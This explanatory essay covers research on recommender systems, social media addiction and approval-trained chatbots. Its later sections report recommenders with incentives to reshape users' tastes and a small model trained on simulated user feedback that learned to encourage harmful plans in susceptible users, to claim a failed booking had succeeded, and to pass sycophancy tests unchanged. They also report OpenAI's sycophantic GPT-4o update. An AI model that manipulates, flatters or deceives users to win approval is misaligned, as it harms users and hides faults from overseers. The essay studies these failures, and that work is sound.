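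The two-self model allows two readings of that 42 per cent. The people who respond most strongly may be glad to discover the title, or they may find it hard to resist. Zielnicki and colleagues think that people who keep subscribing are probably getting more out of the service, but they decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit from recommendations, because different mechanisms would have different implications for welfare. Five of the six worked at Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor, so they had some reason to claim more. Their caution is justified, because even measurements of engagement as good as theirs cannot be used to tell which row of the table a company is in.

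### Asking users what they want

The most direct fix is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each participant's tweets according to that person's answers and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. People's considered preferences can be one-sided too, so a feed that followed them might satisfy each user and still be bad for political life. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, though, so there were few civil posts from opponents to include.

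Companies also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, rather than to rank every post. A company could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the first table of sessions, users at the start want five items and consume six, while users of the more moreish content want five and consume nine.

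Break reminders are another way to test how moreish content is. Users who are still interested will carry on after a reminder, while those who have continued only on impulse will tend to leave, so if many people leave, the content is probably very moreish. The company could also track visitor numbers. Longer sessions from a shrinking number of visitors suggest that it has been making its content more moreish to their detriment.

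### Enrichment, temptation and the outside option

Other researchers have tried to build the distinction into the recommender itself. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is what the user really gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. When choosing, the user picks whatever has the highest value of:

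choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and is low for people who give in easily. The following example uses invented scores and a λ of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Gambling online (off the platform) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
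| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the user would otherwise gamble. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user ignores it and gambles, getting an enrichment of 0. If it recommends the science show, the user watches it and gets 5. If it adds the cat video, the user picks that instead and gets only 1. An extra recommendation can therefore do a great deal of harm in this model, whereas in an ordinary model of choice it can do none, because the user can ignore it.

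If the user would otherwise revise for an exam, the platform should recommend nothing, because the user would choose any of the three programmes over revision, including the documentary. A platform that knows only that gambling and revision are equally likely should recommend the science show, which gives 5 in either case. Recommending nothing gives an average of 4.5, and recommending the documentary gives 4.

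Anwar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform does best by choosing at each step the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user will do something else instead. A recommender that simply offered the most enriching items would fill people's queues with films they keep putting off. For example, one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is almost four hours long, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

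To apply the rule, the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation separately by comparing ratings with choices. This assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, which is plausible when they have had time to think about a film, but less so when they give a star rating while still excited by a cliffhanger. The platform also needs to know how enriching users' alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring with short surveys.

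The researchers tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, and then on real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The site has no record of which recommendations people saw or turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also treated the ratings as pure measures of enrichment. In both tests the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings, but the simulated choices followed the model's own assumptions about how people behave. No test has yet shown that the method helps real users.

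The method is also demanding for a company, since following it sometimes means sending users away from the platform. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates a recommender for outings that has the explicit option of making no suggestion. One version suggests a restaurant across town only if it is likely enough that the user's enjoyment will outweigh the time and money spent getting there.

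### Return visits as a signal

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for evidence of value to users in behaviour that companies already record. They reason that people keep returning to a platform that benefits them, while the pull of a session that was only moreish soon wears off. In their model, each session raises the chance of another visit through an impulsive effect that fades quickly and an effect of real value that fades slowly. The software can estimate how much each kind of content contributes to each effect by comparing what a user saw with when they returned, and then rank content by its contribution to the slow effect.

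In the main simulations, the impulsive effect faded four times as fast as the effect of value. After one unit of time, about 2 per cent of the impulsive effect remained, compared with 37 per cent of the effect of value. With enough data, the method recovered both effects accurately, and recommendations based on the effect of value gave simulated users much more value than recommendations based on engagement. When the researchers made both effects fade at the same rate, the method could no longer separate value from impulse.

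This is a serious problem for using return visits to detect addiction. Heroin users, smokers and Schüll's gamblers return for years, and incentive sensitisation would make the impulsive pull last longer with use. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. They expect return visits to be a better guide than clicks for users as a whole, which is reasonable because most users of a platform are not addicted to it. But the method could count the habits of the most compulsive users as the platform's greatest successes. The researchers also warn against maximising only the number of daily users, because a platform could do that by making every session moreish enough to bring people back the next day.

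### Making users easier to predict or please

The discussion so far has assumed that users' tastes are fixed and that software serves them more or less well. A recommender system could also raise its score by changing those tastes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is among those who have argued that this is a predictable result of how some systems learn. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have an incentive "to shift user preferences so they are easier to satisfy".

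A recommender system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the system's score, even if the software has no plan and no understanding of people. Suppose a user with varied tastes clicks on 30 out of every 100 recommendations. A system uses the first 20 to show outrage videos, and the user clicks on only 4 of them but gradually acquires a taste for the genre. If the user then clicks on 48 of the remaining 80, the total is 52 clicks instead of 30. A system that maximises only the next click has no incentive to show videos that do poorly at first, but one that learns by trial and error to maximise clicks over all 100 recommendations may start showing them.

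Making systems short-sighted, so that they gain nothing from later changes in the user, is the obvious safeguard, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that it can fail. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between an action that gave it an extra half-point immediately and one that added a full point to its next round. The researchers set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, and with a standard learning method it chose the half-point, as intended.

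They then trained many copies of the program side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now gave up the half-point to improve the next round. None of them had a long-term goal, but selection favoured copies that happened to have improved their own future circumstances. A company that tries several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one people use most is selecting similarly, even if each version is optimised only for the next click.

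Krueger and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simple simulated news site, where the software tried to predict which type of article each user would click on. Seeing an article at the top of the page made a user more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. The software could therefore become more accurate by narrowing users' interests or by driving away users who were hard to predict. With 20 copies competing, the software became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left.

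The researchers had built these changes into the simulation, so it cannot show that real readers react this way. It does show that a different training method can increase the changes even when the software's stated goal stays the same. The effect appeared only in systems that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Below that, the competing copies changed users less than ordinary training did, which suggests that the problem could go unnoticed until the software became more accurate. Moving the copies between groups of users, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, solved the problem in the simple test but not on the news site.

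Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes adapt to what they expect the system to offer. They took this idea from a theory developed by B. Douglas Bernheim, one of the economists behind the hot and cold states of drug use, and others. Users with particular tastes chose more predictably, so a system could get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with one that maximised engagement over a series of recommendations.

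| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by pushing nearly everyone towards the same narrow set of tastes. Users' eventual choices were worth about nothing by their original standards. The short-sighted system moved people in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced the long-term system's engagement by almost a third.

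Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and they say that not every real setting is like that. Their penalty also has a weakness, because people's tastes ought to be able to change. The penalty therefore also compares users' tastes with how they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Even with this comparison, it treats someone who comes to love opera through a good recommendation as possibly manipulated.

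The difficulty goes beyond this particular penalty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) sets out a general mathematical framework for AI systems that can influence the standards people judge them by. The same event may then have different values under a person's old and new preferences. The paper compares eight natural definitions of serving such a person, and each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical. Chatbots that learn from users' approval face the same difficulty.

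If a system succeeded in making a person easier to please, they would be getting what they wanted by their new standards and might enjoy it, rather than feeling compelled without joy. If they could still complain, they would complain about everything they had stopped caring about. This outcome is much closer to empty bliss than anything in the Twitter audit, but so far it has appeared only in simulations.

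### Evidence from real platforms

There is little evidence that deployed systems do this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also noted that YouTube, Meta and others had begun to use reinforcement learning in recommender systems, so the incentive is more than hypothetical.

The best-known claim of this kind was that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to ever more extreme political videos. Milli and colleagues recount that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Many of them may already have been looking for such material. In an experiment published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues changed how posts were ranked on Facebook and Instagram. They found no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards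 the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

These results count against the idea that feeds quickly change people's politics, but they don't settle the narrower claim about tastes. Someone's views on the other party could stay the same while their viewing became more repetitive and easier to predict. Three months may also be too short for changes to appear, and an experiment on some of a platform's users cannot detect changes that affect everyone. For example, if writers learn that angry posts get attention and write more of them, both groups in the experiment will see angrier posts.

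Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix viewing would be much less diverse if the company used its old recommendation method or recommended only popular titles. This is weak evidence against the fear that personalised recommendations steer everyone towards the same few programmes. However, they compared recommenders and did not follow individuals to see whether their tastes narrow.

A more direct test would be to give some users random recommendations for a year, then show all users the same selection and compare how predictable the two groups' choices had become. This would be expensive for the company, since Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that users given random recommendations would watch about 16 per cent less during that year.

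## Experiments and trials on social media use

Researchers can learn how a platform affects people without changing what it recommends, by paying or helping some users to stop and comparing them with users who carry on. Comparing heavy users with light ones would be cheaper, but unhappy people may turn to their phones more often, so researchers could mistake an effect of unhappiness for its cause. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tried such comparisons on data from their own experiment, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes the opposite of the experimental result.

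Taking a platform away also helps distinguish compulsion from intense pleasure. People who use it compulsively and get little from it should feel better without it, while those who enjoy it thoroughly and have little else should feel worse.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The best-known early experiment took place before the 2018 US midterm elections. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and reported the results in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Among the 1,637 people analysed, those who deactivated scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who stayed. A gain of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The people who deactivated also said they spent more time offline, and they kept using Facebook less after the study ended.

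The 2025 study was about 20 times larger. Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore experienced leaving, but one stayed away five weeks longer. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

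Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 52 people in every 100. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions about emotional state, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. The improvement from leaving Facebook was about 22 per cent as large, and the improvement from leaving Instagram about 15 per cent. The Instagram result is also less certain, because it fell short of the researchers' own threshold once they adjusted for testing 61 main outcomes, most of them political.

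Some groups may have gained more. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, and the gains from leaving Facebook were larger among people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find a group that stands out by chance. The finding about young women is more credible than an unexpected one would be, because it fits a worry that critics of Instagram had raised before the study.

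The effects were small partly because people spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, so their total phone use didn't change. Those who left Facebook moved roughly three-quarters of the time they saved to other apps and used their phones about 9 minutes a day less. The experiment therefore compared using Instagram with spending a little more time on TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. People in the 2018 experiment reported a larger shift to offline activities, but nobody measured it.

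The volunteers were also unusual. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platform could not take part. People who felt unable to stop would be unlikely to volunteer, so these averages are weak evidence about the most compulsive users. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

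About 90 per cent of the comparison group used the platform on any given day before the study, and about 90 per cent did so again after their week away. These figures do not measure time spent on the platform, which may have fallen.

Seven earlier experiments, in which people gave up social media for at least a week, found improvements averaging 0.11 standard deviations. The largest estimate, 0.47, came from a study of only 140 people, and studies that small can easily produce large effects by chance. The much larger 2025 study gives a better estimate of how much an average volunteer gains by leaving one platform. That gain is too small to suggest that most users were miserable and trapped, though any gain from leaving is some evidence against their having been blissful.

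### Blocking the internet on phones

A stricter experiment stopped people from replacing one app with another. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone owners to install software that cut off all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. One group blocked the internet on their phones for the first two weeks, and the other group for the next two.

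Only 119 participants, about a quarter, kept the block in place for at least 10 of the 14 days, although 83 per cent had said at the start that they were motivated to use their phones less. The researchers paid everyone whether or not they kept to the plan, and included those who didn't in the main analysis as long as they answered the surveys.

In the first group, whose internet was blocked for two weeks, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Their well-being rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.09 points among those still waiting for the block. Judging by the standard errors that Castelo and colleagues report, the 0.31-point difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or about four times the effect of leaving Facebook. People who answered text messages about their mood during those two weeks rated it 6.6 out of 10 on average if their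 internet was blocked and 6.0 if it was not. Some of that gap may have existed already, because the first group reported slightly higher well-being before the block began.

Participants also did better on an attention test in which they had to press a key when they saw a city and hold back when they saw a mountain. The improvement was about as large as the decline from ten years of ageing. This is useful evidence because people who expect to feel better can say they do even if they feel no different, but it is harder to improve a test score through expectation alone.

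After the block ended, the first group's screen time rose to 265 minutes a day, still 49 minutes below where it had started. The group kept a little over half of its gain in well-being.

Castelo and colleagues point out that symptoms of depression fell by more than the average effect of antidepressants, but the comparison is misleading. Trials of antidepressants measure how much better patients do on the drug than on a placebo, and many patients improve on the placebo. Castelo's figure compares people before and after a change that they may have guessed was meant to help them. The researchers acknowledge that expectations may have contributed and that their sample differed from the patients in clinical studies. About a third of the participants also dropped out before the last survey, and they had started with worse mental health than those who stayed.

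Still, blocking everything may plausibly help more than blocking one app. Participants spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, and slept a little more, which seemed to explain part of the gain in well-being. Their phones may therefore have harmed them less through their content than by crowding out other activities. This would be a mild form of the second failure, in which a pleasant activity displaces the rest of life. But the block also removed news, maps, work email and online shopping, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from losing feeds that software had ranked to hold people's attention.

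### How much use comes from self-control problems

Removal experiments show whether people are better off without a product, but not how much of their use they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set out to measure this in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used an app on their Android phones to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen beforehand.

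To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Using less weakened the habit, and after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

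To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted them and kept using them to the end of the study. People with no self-control problem would have had little reason to do this, since they could stop when they wanted to. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

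The high take-up contrasts with Castelo's experiment, in which three-quarters of people failed to keep a total block. People seem much better at sticking to limits they have chosen for themselves than at giving up the internet. The take-up also helps to show who can stop the use of a product. The woman with the brain stimulator needed her family to restrict her access, whereas most of these users could restrict their own with a simple app.

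The last step combines the two measurements. A limit that saves 22 minutes today also weakens tomorrow's habit, so the savings build up. The bonus can be used to estimate roughly how much, because it cut use by 56 minutes in one period and then by 19 and 12 minutes in later periods without payment. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, the later cuts would add up to about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut. By the same reasoning, a permanent cut of 22 minutes would eventually grow to about 42. The paper's full model, which also allows for how people think about the future, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

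The 48 minutes is therefore a projection from the model, unlike the 22 minutes, which the experiment measured. If habits multiply the effect in this way, the limits should have saved more time as the weeks went by, but their effect declined slightly. Allcott and colleagues note that this is consistent with some loss of motivation, and people who gradually loosened their limits could have hidden the growth that the model predicts. Even so, the experiment directly supports a figure of about 16 per cent, while the 31 per cent figure depends on the model.

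The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, which assumes that people plan ahead. Participants heard about the bonus three weeks before it began. A consumer who planned ahead would have started cutting down at once, because a strong habit is worth less once use costs more. Before the bonus began, participants cut down only 12 per cent as much as the model predicts for such a consumer, and possibly not at all. Yet they correctly forecast that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended, so they understood how habits work but did not take this into account when deciding how much to use their phones.

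*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, shows that people differ widely. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42 per cent did not want to change it, and about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

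The estimate compares what people do with what they would have chosen in advance, so, like the two-self model, it can count an enjoyable hour as excess. The bonus gives some evidence about enjoyment, because people who cut their use by 39 per cent reported no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Most of the minutes they gave up seem to have added little to their happiness.

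The true figure could be higher or lower than the study's estimate. The study took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were spending more time on screens, and before short videos spread across most platforms. The researchers walked participants through setting limits, which probably encouraged more of them to do so. The six apps included web browsers, so the estimate includes some activity other than social media use. When the researchers adjusted the sample to better match the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

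### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Economists can estimate what a platform is worth to its users by asking how much money they would need to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) noticed that this question assumes everyone else stays on the platform. They asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions, with real money at stake.

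The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked them to assume that other participating students at their university would also be offered money to leave. The averages fell to $39 and $37, which suggests that people value the platforms partly because their friends are there.

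In the last question, all participating students, including the person answering, would leave the platform together. The average user was now willing to pay $24 for four weeks without TikTok and $6 for four weeks without Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something.

The answers are consistent if being the only person off the platform makes a user worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues define the value of using a platform that everyone else uses as a user's well-being on it minus their well-being off it. A user who is $24 worse off because TikTok exists, but would still need to be paid $55 to leave while everyone else stays, must expect to be $79 worse off after leaving than if nobody used TikTok. The following table applies this calculation to the average user of each platform, with a campus where nobody uses it as the zero point.

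| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except this student | −$79 | −$53 |

Each student is better off joining than staying out, but the average user would be better off still if the platform did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It could happen to people with perfect self-control who enjoy every minute they spend on the app, so theories of dopamine, tolerance or wanting can't explain it. The harm comes from what other people do, so staying away doesn't protect users as it does in the two-self model.

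*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later brief on the experiment, reports why users who wanted the platform gone kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of these TikTok users. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. In Castelo's experiment, the people most afraid of missing out gained the most from the block, perhaps because their phones had been showing them what their friends were doing without them.

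Bursztyn and colleagues asked students the same questions about map apps, to check whether their answers about social media reflected a dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. Students placed a high value on having map apps, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. This rules out a general hostility to phone apps, but not a specific disapproval of social media.

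The size of the trap is uncertain for other reasons. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass departure was also hypothetical for most of them, since it would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. The results for TikTok are inconsistent too. 60 per cent of its users would pay to remove it from campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. The questions differ, and a student might want a month's break for the whole campus without wanting TikTok to disappear for good, but the gap is still a reason to treat the dollar amounts as rough.

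The trap also affects how to read the removal experiments. Participants left Facebook or Instagram while most of their friends stayed, so missing out offset some of any benefit of leaving. If a whole school or town left together, the average gain might be larger than 0.06 standard deviations, but these experiments don't measure how much larger.

It also suggests different remedies. Time limits help someone who struggles with self-control, but they do nothing about friends who are still online. A group of American parents addresses this with the Wait Until 8th pledge, in which families promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same year at the same school have signed.

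### The dispute over the word addiction

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song conclude in their brief that many people are addicted to social media. Other researchers think only a few users are. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram. About 18 per cent agreed that they were at least somewhat addicted to it, but only 2 per cent had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think frequent use is mostly habit, such as automatically reaching for a phone while waiting for something.

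The researchers also argue that calling a habit an addiction does harm. In a second study, they prompted some users to think of their social media use as an addiction, and those users felt less in control of it. Someone who believes they are addicted may give up on changing a habit they could break by moving an icon or turning off notifications.

The 2 per cent figure is rough, since it represents about eight people in a sample of 380. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of 254 million American social media users, so if the figure held for all of them, it would represent about 5 million people.

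Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions, so clinicians and the economists could both be right about the same people. Clinicians diagnosing a behavioural addiction look for several signs of lost control and harm, as with gambling disorder, and a person either meets the threshold or does not. Under the economists' definition, addiction is a matter of degree, so someone who spends ten minutes a day more than they planned, and forms a habit of it, counts as slightly addicted.

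Questionnaire results are also hard to interpret, because a single sign of addiction is weak evidence of a condition that a doctor would treat. In the 2020 experiment, 41 per cent of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of severe addiction, and 84 per cent had at least one milder sign. But the milder signs included checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70 per cent did, and many of them presumably use the phone as an alarm clock.

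Defenders of the economists' use of "addiction" can reply that harm need not be clinical to matter. The projected 48 minutes a day comes to about 290 hours a year. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $80 a year, and $20.3 billion a year nationally. A government might well act on a loss of that total size, even though no individual would seek treatment over $80.

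They compare this with the benefits of the platforms, which various studies put at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year for each platform in the United States. On those figures, people use social media too much but are still much better off with it. However, the studies estimate how much people would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right about the trap, some of that payment would compensate people for being left out, a harm the platforms themselves created.

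A minority of social media users probably keep using it despite harm and a wish to stop, and so count as addicted in the sense used here, but there is no good estimate of the size of this group. Far more people use social media somewhat more than they intended, which modestly impairs their concentration and has little measurable effect on their happiness. Their experience is poor evidence for an argument that compares feeds to heroin, but it does show that a product can take up hours of people's time each week without clinically addicting them or giving them much pleasure.

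### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing their platforms, and awarded $6 million in damages. The claim concerned design features, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, rather than particular posts. Allcott and colleagues describe the case as the first on social media addiction to reach trial, and thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. The judge refused a new trial in June, and an appeal followed in July. Another trial against Meta began in August.

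The verdict is a finding about one person and two companies. Jurors in a Californian civil case decide whether a claim is more likely to be true than not, and only nine of the twelve need to agree. They can reasonably conclude that a platform harmed K.G.M. even if it does the average user almost no harm, just as a drug that is safe for most patients can injure one. The verdict therefore does not show how many other people the platforms have harmed, and a verdict for the companies would not have shown that the platforms are harmless.

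The jury also saw internal company documents, which are good evidence of what employees knew and were trying to do. That matters a lot in deciding whether a company took reasonable care. The documents are weaker evidence of what the product did to its users, because a company can try to make a product addictive and fail, or make one addictive without meaning to. Slot machine makers, for example, deliberately built near misses into their games, but researchers still have not reliably shown that near misses make people play longer.

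The experiments cannot show whether the jury was right. They studied adults, but much of the public argument is about children and teenagers, who may form habits more easily and be less aware of their lack of self-control. They also removed or limited whole apps, so they do not show what an endless feed or autoplay does by itself. Allcott and colleagues think courts and regulators need to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both keep people on the app longer, but given the choice in advance, people would keep the engaging feature and turn off the addictive one. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by letting users decide each evening whether autoplay will be on the next day, then comparing those choices with how long the same people watch when it is on.

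## Chatbots trained to win approval

Of the products in wide use, chatbots come closest to a pleasure-maximising AI. A chatbot composes each reply for one person, whereas a recommender system can only choose from what other people have made. The chatbot can draw on everything that person has just written and, in some products, on a record of earlier conversations. Companies also train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the replies, and approval is closer to a person's own judgement of an experience than minutes watched or money bet.

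Chatbots trained to win approval are still some way from pleasure-maximising AI, because approval is a proxy for pleasure too. Someone may approve of a reply because it fixed a spreadsheet or because it took their side in a quarrel. They usually decide within a minute or two, before they know how the advice turns out.

### How training on approval works

A company starts with a language model trained to predict text in an enormous collection of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two stages. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely.

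People could never rate all the replies this takes. A common solution, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) outline in *Who's in Charge?*, is to train a second model to predict human judgements. This is called a preference model. Typically, raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the preference model learns to give each reply a score such that:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

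Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a frank one 60 per cent of the time. The preference model will then score the flattering reply about 0.4 higher. A chatbot that maximises this score will flatter everyone, even though 40 per cent of the ratings favoured the frank reply, unless another part of its training prevents this. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a fixed habit of flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy.

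Companies now also use other reward signals, including some based on written principles. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central part, however. That feedback can come from paid raters or from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Feedback from users is free and plentiful, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model trained on it can learn to treat users differently from one another, because they reveal a great deal about themselves as they chat. With paid raters, a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

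The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a therapy-like setting, users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them and even offering practical tips. In another setting, users asked for a ticket but could not see that the booking software had failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

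Most people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so when Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment, they made only 2 per cent of users susceptible in this way. The model learned to identify these users from clues in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice. Nobody had told it to treat the two groups differently, but doing so was the only way to get the highest possible approval from both.

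A company would have trouble noticing this behaviour, because the model that had learned to target the 2 per cent scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it led to a subtler fault, as the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began asking users whether they really wanted to make the trip.

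These experiments used simulated users instead of real people, and a model that was small even in 2024. The simulated users' approval depended on their instructions, so the results cannot show how many real users would reward bad advice. They do show that a model can learn to exploit susceptible users even when there are few of them and it has no plan to manipulate people.

### The GPT-4o update

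On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had learned too much from approval. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

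OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 |
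|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank reply when the thumbs-up signal counts for a tenth of the total score and the flattering reply when that signal counts for half, even though the scores each signal gives the two replies stay the same.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this "the wrong call". When a company uses approval both to train a model and to check the result, as OpenAI did, the check cannot reveal that people are approving of the wrong things.

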